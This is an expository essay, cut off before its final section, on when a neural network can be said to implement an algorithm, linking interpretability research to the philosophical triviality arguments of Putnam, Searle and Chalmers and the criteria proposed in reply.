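# When a Neural Network Implements the Algorithm That Interpretability Research Attributes to It

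## Functions, algorithms and the claim that a network runs one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Its findings are often claims that a network runs a particular algorithm, such as a certain method for adding two numbers or a certain series of steps for picking the right name to finish a sentence. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which may number in the billions, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the steps in, so researchers try to work out afterwards what procedure the parameters carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to think about this: networks learn parameters that implement algorithms, and different parts of a network learn different steps.

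Most of the difficulty lies in the word "implement". A system implements an algorithm when it really carries out the algorithm's steps. Philosophers were arguing about what this requires decades before anyone asked it about a language model.

### Hidden states

A neural network is a chain of functions. The first takes the input, a list of numbers x, and returns another list, h₁ = f₀(x). The second takes h₁ and returns h₂ = f₁(h₁), and so on through the layers, until a final function returns the output, usually a probability for each possible answer. Each intermediate list is a vector called a hidden state, and its entries are called activations. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

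Researchers can read and overwrite any of these numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this with the unlimited access to a brain that cognitive scientists can only imagine. They add that, according to many authors, a scientist with such access would still be far from explaining thought. The same holds for a network, because a complete record of its hidden states is a long table of decimals with no labels showing which numbers belong to which step of which procedure.

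### One task, several algorithms

A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure with named intermediate steps, and different algorithms can compute the same function. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a minimal example with two procedures, "double the input, then add two" and "add one, then double the sum", which produce the same output for every input. Starting from 3, the first passes through 6 and the second through 4, and both end at 8.

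Interpretability researchers have borrowed a richer example, the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used. The input is four objects in two pairs, and the answer is True when both pairs match or neither does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the label as (w = x) = (y = z). So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False because only one pair matches. The task requires judging a relation between relations, which made it a popular test of abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees pass it, but pigeons have not, and two-year-old children can pass with some symbolic help from the experimenter.

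There are many ways to get the right answers:

| Algorithm | Intermediate values | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Both relations | "First pair same?" and "second pair same?" | Check whether the two values agree |
| Left relation only | "First pair same?" | Compare that value with the second pair of objects directly |
| First object | A copy of the first object | Work out the answer from the copy and the other three objects |
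| Lookup table | None | Find the row for these four objects |

On (A, B, C, C), the algorithm that uses both relations records "no" and "yes" and returns False because they differ. The first-object algorithm records only A and also returns False.

Behaviour is evidence against the lookup table, at least in its literal form. With ten possible objects the table needs 10,000 rows, and an eleventh object adds 4,641 rows that have no answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues represented each object by a random vector, trained a three-layer network on the task and tested it on vectors that were not in its training data. It made no mistakes, so it cannot have been looking up answers in a table of its training examples. The other three algorithms also make no mistakes on new objects, so more test questions would not help to choose between them.

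Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a stranger alternative that, like the natural algorithm, has two intermediate variables. One holds "first pair same?". The other holds the final answer, computed from all four objects in a single step, and the output is a copy of it. The value of "first pair same?" is therefore correct on every input but has no influence on the output. "Second pair same?" is not a variable, though anyone can recover it by checking whether the two variables agree. A researcher who looked only for the right information would find everything the natural algorithm computes, even though the system works differently. Changing an intermediate value reveals the difference, which is why researchers write algorithms as causal models, sets of variables on which one can intervene.

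Many experiments on language models use another task, indirect object identification. For example, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and breaks off at "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". For this task, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm with one intermediate value, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm returns B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

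### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr made the distinction between function and algorithm standard in cognitive science. By the 1970s he had grown dissatisfied with research that recorded from single brain cells. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) imagined that someone found a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. The discovery would show that the cell exists, but not why it does or how the brain could construct it from the outputs of other cells. Someone who really knew the answers could program a computer to do what the cell does.

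Marr's remedy was to separate three kinds of question, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system realises them. Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register, an example described in the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational level is the theory of addition, the algorithmic level is the method of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the implementation level is the wires and transistors.

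*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a sample claim at each level about a language model that writes grammatical sentences. The computational claim is "This model can complete sentences grammatically." The algorithmic claim is "It finds the subject, then the subject's number, then the matching verb." The implementation claim is "These neurons encode the number of the subject."

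Researchers who mix the levels can disagree even when their findings are compatible. Modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, is a much-studied case. Sharkey and colleagues recall that a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to do it with a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, and that researchers understood this only in retrospect. Later analyses of other networks trained on the same task seemed to contradict one another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that ignored the levels. In its account, the circuits differed, but a more abstract description covered them all. Whether two networks "run the same algorithm" thus depends partly on how much detail one counts as part of the algorithm.

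### What the claim asserts

A claim that a network implements an algorithm specifies the algorithm and where in the network its intermediate values are. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand in which these locations are easy to see. It solves hierarchical equality for inputs x₁ to x₄, and the four units of its first hidden layer hold ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two units are both zero if x₁ and x₂ are equal; otherwise, one is positive and the other is zero. The value of "First pair same?" is therefore located in those two units, and one reads it by checking whether they are equal. The other two units do the same for the second pair.

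Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not find separate groups of units that played these roles in their trained network. They found both relations only after rotating the hidden state, which means describing it by weighted sums of many units instead of by individual units. On that evidence, they concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". This claim goes well beyond saying that the network gets the answers right or that its hidden state contains the right information.

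Whether such a claim is true matters in practice mainly for prediction. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who has solved hierarchical equality for pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child is really comparing two judgements of sameness, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same procedure ought to work for arrows without further teaching. If the child fails, the intermediate value that seemed to stand for sameness in the earlier test did so at most within some narrow range of objects.

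The obvious algorithm for a task can be a poor predictor of how a language model performs. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. Counting one letter at a time would work about equally well for both lengths. Someone who tested the model only on lists of 30 and concluded that it was counting would wrongly expect similar accuracy on lists of 29.

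### Networks without matching parts

All of this assumes that the steps of an algorithm correspond to parts of the network. Morrison thinks this assumption has not been fruitful. Researchers have matched steps to parts for only a few circuits, tasks and networks, and perhaps most networks have no such parts. Some philosophers and neuroscientists go further and deny that algorithms describe what happens in networks. For some of them, an algorithm is a useful fiction, like Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets but got the causes wrong.

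Morrison instead proposes defining implementation by learning speed. A network that has learned 2x + 2 might double and then add two, or add one and then double. If it doubles first, it can get to 4x + 2 by changing one number, while 4x + 4 takes two changes. If it adds first, 4x + 4 takes one change, since it equals 4(x + 1), and 4x + 2 takes two, since it equals 4(x + ½). A network that had merely memorised its training examples would have no advantage in learning either function. So one retrains the network on each new function and sees which it learns faster.

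Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tried this on 100 small networks that had all learned 2x + 2 from different random starting weights. They retrained each network on six pairs of new functions and assigned it an algorithm if it learned the predicted function faster in at least five pairs. They classified 13 networks as 2x + 2, 54 as 2(x + 1), and 33 as neither. If each pair were a coin toss, about 22 of the 100 networks would be assigned an algorithm, far fewer than the 67 that were. But the six pairs are very similar, so a network that learns one kind of function faster in the first pair will probably do so in the rest. The result shows that networks differ consistently in what they learn quickly, but it takes a further argument to show that they differ in algorithm.

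Morrison and colleagues also describe a case that is awkward for their own proposal. They built a tiny network by hand whose parts plainly match 2x + 2. Under ordinary training, its learning speeds also indicate 2x + 2. Under a learning rule that also pulls the weights towards one another, the same network learns 4x + 4 faster and so counts as running 2(x + 1), even though it processes inputs in the same way as before. Morrison accepts that a network's algorithm may depend on its learning rule, and argues that this is less objectionable than it first appears. It is still a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what a finished network is doing now. Learning speed seems to be better evidence of what the network would become under further training. The method also cannot apply to a system that no longer learns, and it might need too much data to be practical for the largest language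 models.

### Mappings that anyone can draw up

The same experiment suggests that missing parts are not the only problem. Morrison and colleagues searched their 100 networks for the two candidate intermediate values, x + 1 and 2x, using a linear decoder, a weighted sum fitted to read a value off the hidden state. The decoder recovered both values perfectly from all three hidden layers. But each value is the input shifted or rescaled, so both can be decoded from any layer that preserves the input, and finding them does not show which one, if either, the network uses.

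One can build a mapping from hidden states to the steps of the algorithm even for an untrained network with random weights. If the network is given a thousand hierarchical equality problems and no two produce the same hidden state, one can write beside each hidden state the values that "first pair same?" and "second pair same?" have for that problem. The mapping is correct for all thousand problems, but it uses the network only to give each problem a distinct label. The same method works equally well for the first-object algorithm, or for a procedure that has nothing to do with equality.

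Describing a network only by its own arithmetic avoids this kind of invention but explains very little. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that every network has a "straightforward explanation" for each output, which is the full trace of the computation that produced it. The trace amounts to a proof that the network gives that output on that input, but it is as long as the computation itself and contains no concept that a person could use.

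A stricter definition could require the algorithm to be much smaller than the network. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) formalizes this requirement by saying that a program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where the function f sets how much compression is required. It also suggests that networks with generic parameters should not be expected to have succinct algorithms. If so, finding a short algorithm that a trained network does implement is a real discovery about that network. But an algorithm's small size does not establish that the network implements it, because the algorithm for hierarchical equality is very short and the thousand-row mapping still attaches it to a random network. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the corresponding point about physical systems in general, and concluded that a definition of implementation that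 requires only a mapping excludes almost nothing.

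## The triviality argument: any physical system can be mapped to any computation

The definition that Putnam and Searle attacked was one that Putnam had done much to establish in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* presents it under the name "simple mapping account". On this account, a physical system performs a computation when two conditions hold:

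- There is a mapping f from the system's physical states to the states of the computation.
- The physical changes keep step with the computational ones. Whenever the system is in a physical state p₁ with f(p₁) = m₁, and the rules of the computation lead from m₁ to m₂, the system goes into a physical state p₂ with f(p₂) = m₂.

The mapping f has to give many physical states the same label, because physics usually allows a system infinitely many states and a program has far fewer. In a digital circuit, for example, f might assign 1 to every voltage between 5 and 10 volts and 0 to every lower voltage.

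According to *Computation in Context* (2024), the account has the advantages of relying only on structure-preserving maps, which mathematicians already understand well, and of fitting many kinds of computational model. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends it as the natural default because it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation. The same program can run on electronic circuits, Victorian gears and levers, or beer cans laid out along a roll of toilet paper, and it is hard to see what shared physical property could go into a definition. But the account does not limit how f groups the physical states. Triviality arguments exploit this freedom. They aim to show that nearly every system meets a definition of implementation for nearly every computation.

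### A pail and a wall

These arguments were originally directed at the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised a problem for it using the example of a pail of water in the sun, which is full of microscopic activity. William Lycan, who first discussed the example in print in 1981, asked whether there was so much activity that, "simply by chance, it might realize a human program for a brief period". If so, the theory would imply that the pail had a mind for as long as the coincidence lasted. Lycan's version is a suggestion that depends on luck, and it does not specify which molecular events would correspond to which steps of the program.

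In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, and again in a 1992 book, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some "pattern of molecule movements" in it had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program. Searle did not describe the pattern or prove that there was one. His claim rests on the textbook definition of a computer, which depends on the assignment of 0s and 1s rather than on any physical effect. On that definition, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn was correct to write that pigeons trained to peck in the right order could carry out a computation. Nobody says that a carburettor could be made out of pigeons, because a carburettor is defined by what it physically does.

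Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall implements WordStar, but he did not think this would help much. His deeper objection was that observers assign computational states to physical things rather than discover them there. This objection would apply even if only a few things qualified as computers.

### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a table of rules for moving between them. The simplest kind takes no input and runs through its states by itself, like a traffic light on a timer.

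Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof step by step. Putnam's example covers seven one-minute intervals, but four are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a rock passes through the physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, one per minute, and that the automaton alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. We can define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄". In the first minute the rock is in s₁, which counts as A. The automaton's rules require B next, and the rock goes into s₂, which counts as B. The other two transitions follow the rules in the same way, so the rock meets both conditions of the simple mapping account.

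Other automata need only other definitions:

| Rules of the automaton | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B, B → A | A | B | A | B |
| A → B, B → C, C → A | A | B | C | A |
| A → B, B → B | A | B | B | B |

The rock does exactly the same thing in all three rows.

Putnam's proof assumes that a system is never in the same complete physical state twice. His reason was that radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary system and keeps changing its state. If the rock were in the same state in the first minute and the second, that state would have to count as both A and B, and the mapping would fail. Chalmers accepts the assumption and adds that the theorem would be strong enough even if it covered only systems that never repeat a state.

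The proof also assumes that one may group physical states with "or", however little they have in common. Otherwise a rock that never repeats a physical state could never return to computational state A. Some critics object that "s₁ or s₃" is not a natural state. Chalmers doubts that anyone can distinguish natural from unnatural states precisely enough to support this objection. A ban on all grouping would also exclude ordinary computers, because a memory cell that holds a 1 at two different times is not in exactly the same physical state both times.

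Putnam's version depends mostly on a further assumption, that only the actual run has to match. Whoever draws up the mapping already has the complete record of what the rock did and only has to label it. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that such mappings are made after the fact, so the person who constructs them does all the work of describing the system. For example, the mapping doesn't cover a fifth minute until somebody has observed s₅, looked up what the automaton does next and added s₅ to the right list.

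Putnam argued that the rock's being in A causes it to go into B, because an all-knowing mathematician who was told the rock's state and all later outside influences on it could work out everything it would do. Chalmers replies that the later influences are not part of the rock's state, so the mathematician's prediction relies partly on information about the period being predicted.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because one cannot choose freely what counts as an input or an output. A rock, for example, cannot receive a question and return an answer. He claimed that any system with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that same relation. This is still surprising. Functionalism, the view that mental states depend on a system's internal organisation, was supposed to improve on behaviourism, the view that they are only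 dispositions to behave in certain ways. If the right behaviour is enough for a system to have any internal organisation that would produce that behaviour, the two views are equivalent.

### What the rock would have done

A working computer differs from Putnam's rock in what it would have done under other conditions. Chalmers argues that a system must also behave correctly under those conditions to implement a computation, and that the rock fails this requirement in two ways.

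Even the changes the rock did go through were not reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a rock warms in the morning sun through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3, and we label these 0, 1, 0, 1. But whether a rock at temperature T goes to T+1 depends on the time of day, so the step from 0 to 1 is due more to the morning sun than to the rock.

The rock also has nothing that corresponds to rules the run never used. Suppose the automaton's table contains C → D and D → C as well as A → B and B → A. A run that starts in A never reaches C, so Putnam's method does not specify which physical states would count as C. Chalmers's stricter definition requires that every state of the automaton have physical states assigned to it and that, for every rule P → Q, the system go into a state labelled Q whenever it is in a state labelled P, however it got there. A system that merely passes through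 the right sequence reproduces a trace of the automaton, which is a record of one run. Chalmers points out that a videotape of a person's life could do the same without being a thinking thing.

Putnam had already dismissed one appeal to what would have happened, because he thought such claims depend on a vague notion of how similar other possible worlds are to ours. Chalmers requires a regularity like that of gravity, which holds whenever two masses are present, not just between 12:00 and 12:07 today. This requirement does not depend on similarity between possible worlds.

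Not everyone accepts the demand. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full theorem and defends only the claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Schweizer imagines a person who works through a rule book by hand, but tosses a coin before each step and follows the rule only on heads. If every toss lands heads, the person reaches the right answer and, in Schweizer's view, has implemented the procedure, although nothing made this outcome reliable. People do call a single lucky run a computation, as the example suggests. But the example has less force against claims about what a system is able to do, which include claims about trained networks, because the person would probably fail on the next run.

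### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows, using systems that contain a clock and a dial, that the stricter definition is still far too easy to meet. A clock is any part of a system that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that has as many settings as needed and stays at its current setting. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock.

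The automaton that defeated the rock had the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. Suppose that a system contains a clock and a dial, and that the dial stands at 1 during the actual run. One can label the system's states like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The system passes only through the states in the upper row. But if the dial had stood at 2, the system would have gone through C, D, C, D, because the clock would still have advanced and the dial would have stayed at 2. So every rule in the table also holds for cases that did not occur. An automaton with more separate sequences of states needs only more dial settings. However, nothing guarantees what follows the clock's last state. Chalmers solves this problem by assuming a clock that never runs out, so each label covers infinitely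 many physical states. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain such a clock.

So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. This construction does not need the assumption that only the actual run has to match, so the trivial result must come from the freedom to group states at will. The system's state when the clock is at 1 and its state when the clock is at 3 have nothing relevant in common except that somebody has labelled both A.

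Chalmers attributes the triviality result to the use of automata without inputs. The rule table of such an automaton can only describe a chain of states that ends in a loop, or several such chains, some of which may join. Each state has only one possible successor, so a clock and a dial can reproduce the whole structure. For this reason, computer scientists hardly ever use such automata.

### A record of inputs

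Inputs make the mapping harder to construct, because the automaton's next state depends on the input as well as the present state. A clock goes through the same series of states whatever the input, so it cannot respond correctly. Relabelling does not always help, because two different histories may leave the system in the same physical state when the automaton should be in two different states. That physical state would then need two labels.

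Chalmers found that an input memory removes this obstacle. An input memory is a part of the system that records past inputs by entering a different state for every possible sequence of them. No two input histories share a physical state, so one can give each history whatever label the automaton's rules require.

A small case shows how little the system has to do. Take a device that answers 0 to everything and keeps a list of the 0s and 1s it has received. Then take an automaton that also answers 0 to everything, but has two internal states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever a 1 arrives. Label each possible list by the number of 1s in it:

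| List so far | Label | Label if a 1 arrives next |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | even | odd |
| 1 | odd | even |
| 1, 0 | odd | even |
| 1, 0, 1 | even | odd |

For any list and any next input, the longer list has the label that the automaton's rules specify, and the outputs match too. The device therefore implements an automaton that keeps track of odd and even by Chalmers's stricter definition, even though the person who wrote the labels did all the counting.

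In Chalmers's own, more extreme example, an automaton exhaustively calculates whether a number is prime and outputs 0 either way. A device that always outputs 0 also implements this automaton if it has an input memory and a dial. The dial accounts for any states that the automaton cannot reach from its starting state. Chalmers calls the result "quite counterintuitive" but sees no way around it for automata of this type. It also implies a slightly odd form of behaviourism. If minds depended on implementing such an automaton, two people who behaved alike would have to be mentally alike, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs.

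This version of the argument applies to neural networks because a trained network, unlike a rock, produces outputs in response to inputs. A hidden state that differs for every input works as a record of the input. The thousand-row mapping for hierarchical equality needed only such a record, and researchers have since proved a theorem about neural networks along similar lines. Chalmers's remedy is to use automata whose states have separate parts that can vary independently, which is one of several conditions that philosophers have proposed adding to the mapping.

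### Strong and weak conclusions

People who discuss these arguments sometimes conflate conclusions of very different strength. The strongest is that every physical system implements every computation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unlimited pancomputationalism. Putnam's proof supports it only for automata without inputs, and only under a definition of implementation that ignores what the system would have done in other circumstances. Searle also hedged his formal statement of the claim, saying that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it.

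If the strongest conclusion were true, a network could implement algorithm A, but this would explain nothing particular to the network, because the desk under the computer would implement A too. Computational theories of mind would fail to distinguish minds from rocks. In computer science, some kinds of machine can compute functions that others cannot, and some algorithms are faster than others, but these differences would no longer be informative about actual machines.

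The conclusion about systems with the right behaviour and a record of their inputs is less damaging, but it directly affects interpretability research. If it held, researchers could still say which function a network computes, but naming an algorithm would add nothing, because every algorithm for that function would fit. Marr's algorithmic level would have no content of its own. A network that solved hierarchical equality would be both comparing two judgements of sameness and working from a copy of the first object, and no measurement of its hidden states could favour one description over the other.

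A still weaker conclusion is that some systems implement several computations at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a device with two input channels and one output. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If "1" means more than 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If "1" means more than 2.5 volts, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Neither labelling needs a strange grouping of states, since each uses a single voltage threshold, and both hold for every possible pair of inputs. Shagrir argues that an engineer could combine such devices into a machine that runs two complicated computations of the same size in the same physical process.

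Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Schweizer thinks that two interpretations are enough to show that there is no fact about which computation a system is "actually" performing. Chalmers replies that one computer can run several programs at once, and that true descriptions are no less true because an observer can choose among them. Chalmers seems to be right about this. Shagrir's device is an AND gate under one labelling and an OR gate under the other, and it is not an XOR gate under either. But one can no longer speak of *the* computation that a system performs. This matters for someone who claims to have found the algorithm in a network, because evidence for one algorithm would not count against another unless the two were shown to be incompatible.

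The weak form of the triviality claim is that every physical system performs some computation. Chalmers accepts this, since even a rock implements an automaton with a single state. Some philosophers find this view too permissive, because it counts hurricanes as computing along with laptops. But a rock and a laptop still perform very different computations, and an explanation can appeal to the difference.

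### Accepting the conclusion

Most philosophers who reply to Putnam try to tighten the definition of implementation. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and argues that it does no harm to count so many systems as implementing a computation. Schweizer thinks the triviality argument threatens only the version of the computational theory of mind on which running the right computation is enough for having a mind, and that this version was always mistaken. Without that premise, nothing absurd follows if a pail of water implements the same computation as a brain. The pail does not talk, plan or play chess, so it has no behavior that a theory of thinking needs to explain.

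This approach treats the conditions that others place on implementation as conditions on a good explanation. A computational theory of the brain would have to start from real inputs and outputs, such as questions heard and sentences spoken. Its internal states would have to correspond to the processes that neuroscientists independently identify as producing the behaviour. It would also have to predict what a person will say and which brain state will come next. Engineers already work this way, and nobody thinks the argument that a wall runs WordStar threatens electrical engineering.

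This is a good defence of cognitive science against the pail example, but it helps less when the candidates are several algorithms for the same network. Unlike the pail, the network has behaviour that needs explaining, but all the candidates predict it equally well. The choice between them therefore depends entirely on the requirement that internal states correspond to the processes at work. An interpretability researcher who followed Schweizer could agree that the network "implements" every candidate and would still have to say which mappings explain anything. Those who prefer a stricter definition face the same problem when they try to say which mappings count as implementations.

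## Conditions proposed to separate implementation from mere mapping

Most proposals for a stricter definition keep the mapping from physical states to computational ones and add a further condition. A good condition excludes the absurd cases without also excluding real computers, so it helps to try each one on the same three systems:

- Putnam's rock, whose successive states somebody has labelled A, B, A, B.
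- Chalmers's system with a clock and a dial, which follows an automaton's rules reliably, but only because of how somebody has labelled its states.
- A pocket calculator that adds as children learn to at school. For 17 + 25 it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, stores a carry of 1, then adds 1, 2 and the carry to get 42. (Most calculators work in binary, but the steps are similar.)

The clock implements a counter, so a condition is not too weak just because it allows that. It is doubtful, though, that the clock also implements, say, an automaton that works through the steps of a long proof.

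### Separate parts

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], and its rules specify how each value in the next list depends on the present list and the input. According to Chalmers, a physical system implements such an automaton when two conditions hold:

- The system's internal states divide into n parts, each in its own physical region, and a mapping takes the states of each part to values of the corresponding item in the list.
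- For every rule, if the parts and inputs are in states that map to the rule's starting point, this causes the system to go into a state, and produce an output, that map to the rule's result.

A small example shows why this is hard to satisfy by relabelling. Take an automaton with two cells, each holding 0 or 1, that swap values at every step, and try to implement it with two clocks that do not affect each other. Let p be a state of the first clock that is labelled 0, and let p′ be the state that always follows it. The swap requires p′ to have the label of the second clock's current state, so p′ would have to be labelled 0 in some cases and 1 in others, which no labelling allows. A clock and a dial fail in the same way, because the clock advances whatever the dial's setting. A rock fails unless its parts happen to influence one another in the right pattern. The calculator passes because the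 cell that holds the carry is separate from the cells that hold the digits, and changing it changes what happens in the tens column.

The condition does not have this effect on automata whose list has only one item, so the result about clocks and dials still holds for them.

The requirement of distinct regions is essential because any list can be rewritten as a single number, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*. For example, [2, 1] becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12, and no other pair gives 12. The rewritten automaton has the same rules but no parts, so writing states as lists achieves nothing unless the items correspond to independent things in the system.

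Chalmers found one kind of false implementation that still meets the conditions. In it, every part records the previous states of all the parts, so no two histories ever share a state, and one can label the parts at will. With three parts, though, the records triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system is larger than the known universe. Chalmers would still like to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but does not work out how.

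Sprevak thinks that components can be gerrymandered much more easily. His construction divides a rock into n neighbouring regions. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem it implements any automaton, and whatever happens at the shared borders can be counted as messages between regions. The whole rock then goes through the states of any automaton with n parts. Sprevak adds that it would not be hard to extend the construction to cover what the rock would have done in other circumstances, but he does not show how. Any such extension would have to avoid the explosive growth that Chalmers describes. As it stands, the construction is mainly a problem for a definition of implementation based only on the actual run.

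Sprevak's complaint that the condition excludes real computers seems stronger. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different values through the same space. Mercury delay lines, an early form of computer memory, stored data as pulses that travelled through the same region one after another. A modern PC moves data around its memory while a program runs and uses pointers to track it. Chalmers acknowledges the problem with pointers and suggests that a weaker kind of independence might be enough.

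A list of values may also leave out part of the algorithm. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a head that moves along a tape one square at a time, so to get from square 1 to square 15,000 it has to pass every square in between. Sprevak objects that a combinatorial-state automaton represents both the head and the tape as items in a list, where any item can depend directly on any other. Someone who thinks the order of access is part of the algorithm would need to add it as a requirement.

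### States that belong together

A different response is to restrict which physical states can share a label. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, traces this idea to a 2009 paper by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who illustrated the problem by comparing a vending machine with a bucket of water. The machine sells a drink for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, so it needs three internal states: empty, 5 cents and 10 cents. In the bucket, each coin dropped makes a unique pattern of ripples, which a device at the surface translates into "nothing", "drink" or "drink and change". With a suitable translation, the bucket behaves exactly like the vending machine, but the ripple patterns that count as "5 cents" have nothing else in common.

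On this view, physical states can share a label only if they are physically alike in some relevant respect. The calculator passes because all the voltages that count as 1 are close together. A rock that warms steadily fails if 0 covers the temperatures T and T+2 but not T+1. The clock also fails if somebody groups its states to suit an unrelated automaton. But a pendulum clock swings left on every odd tick and right on every even one, so the labels A, B, A, B would be natural for it. This seems right, since the pendulum really does alternate.

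"Physically alike" is vague, which is one reason Chalmers did not rely on natural states. Schiller tries to make it precise with a test: two physical states count as the same computational state only if one could swap them without disturbing the organisation of the system's behaviour. Swapping two slightly different "5 cents" states makes no difference in the vending machine. In the bucket, a swap changes all the later ripples, and somebody would have to redo the translation at the surface.

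The test works less well for the clock, which has no outputs to translate. Replacing its first state with its third, also labelled A, still leaves the labels continuing B, A, B. Excluding the clock would require the later physical states to stay the same too, but then a calculator with one slightly warmer cell might also fail the test.

The "robust mapping account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Anderson and Piccinini (2024), uses information instead of similarity. States and transitions must match, and every physical state with a given label must also be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the label is. The rock fails because someone who knows that it is at T+2 knows that this is the *second* 0, which the label alone does not reveal. The clock fails for the same reason. So does the device from Chalmers's argument that records all its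 inputs, because the list 1, 0, 1 reveals much more than the label "even". A calculator passes as long as the exact voltage in a cell reveals nothing beyond the digit. But a strict reading might exclude real calculators, because their voltages can drift as the battery runs down, hinting at how long they have been working.

### Simple translations

The mappings for rocks and buckets are suspicious partly because making them requires doing the computation. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, an online essay, replaces the rock with a list of consecutive integers. If we pair step N of any computation with the integer N, the list "implements" the computation. But the pairing is itself a list of the computation's steps, so whoever writes it must already have worked them out.

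Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) turns this suspicion into a formal criterion. An interpretation of a system consists of one function that maps the system's physical states to states of an abstract machine, and another that maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. If the machine would behave a certain way under other conditions, the system must behave in the corresponding way under the corresponding conditions. Among rival interpretations that meet this requirement, one prefers the simplest, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the interpretation.

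The calculator does well on this condition because a short rule about voltages and digit positions is enough to read every sum it will ever do. The rock's mapping is a table of arbitrary physical states that gets longer with every minute of the run, so the rock does badly.

The clock is a harder case. The rule "At tick n, give the automaton's state after n steps" is short if the automaton has short rules, even though applying it requires running the automaton, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and not its running time. The rule is still longer than "tick n means the number n", so a comparison of simplicity rules it out. But simplicity cannot be the only consideration, since the simplest mapping gives every state the same label. A limit on the decoder's running time would address the clock more directly. Reading a digit off the calculator takes the same small effort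 however hard the sum was, whereas reading the automaton's state off the clock takes as much work as the whole computation.

Virtual memory looks like a counterexample to the simplicity criterion. An operating system scatters a program's data over chips and disk and moves it as needed, so a mapping from physical states to the program's variables might have to be very complicated. Millhouse, in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, replies that critics overstate the complexity, and that such cases may even favour simplicity over other criteria. One reason to agree is that the computer keeps a table of where the data is, so the mapping needs only a rule for reading that table.

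### Content

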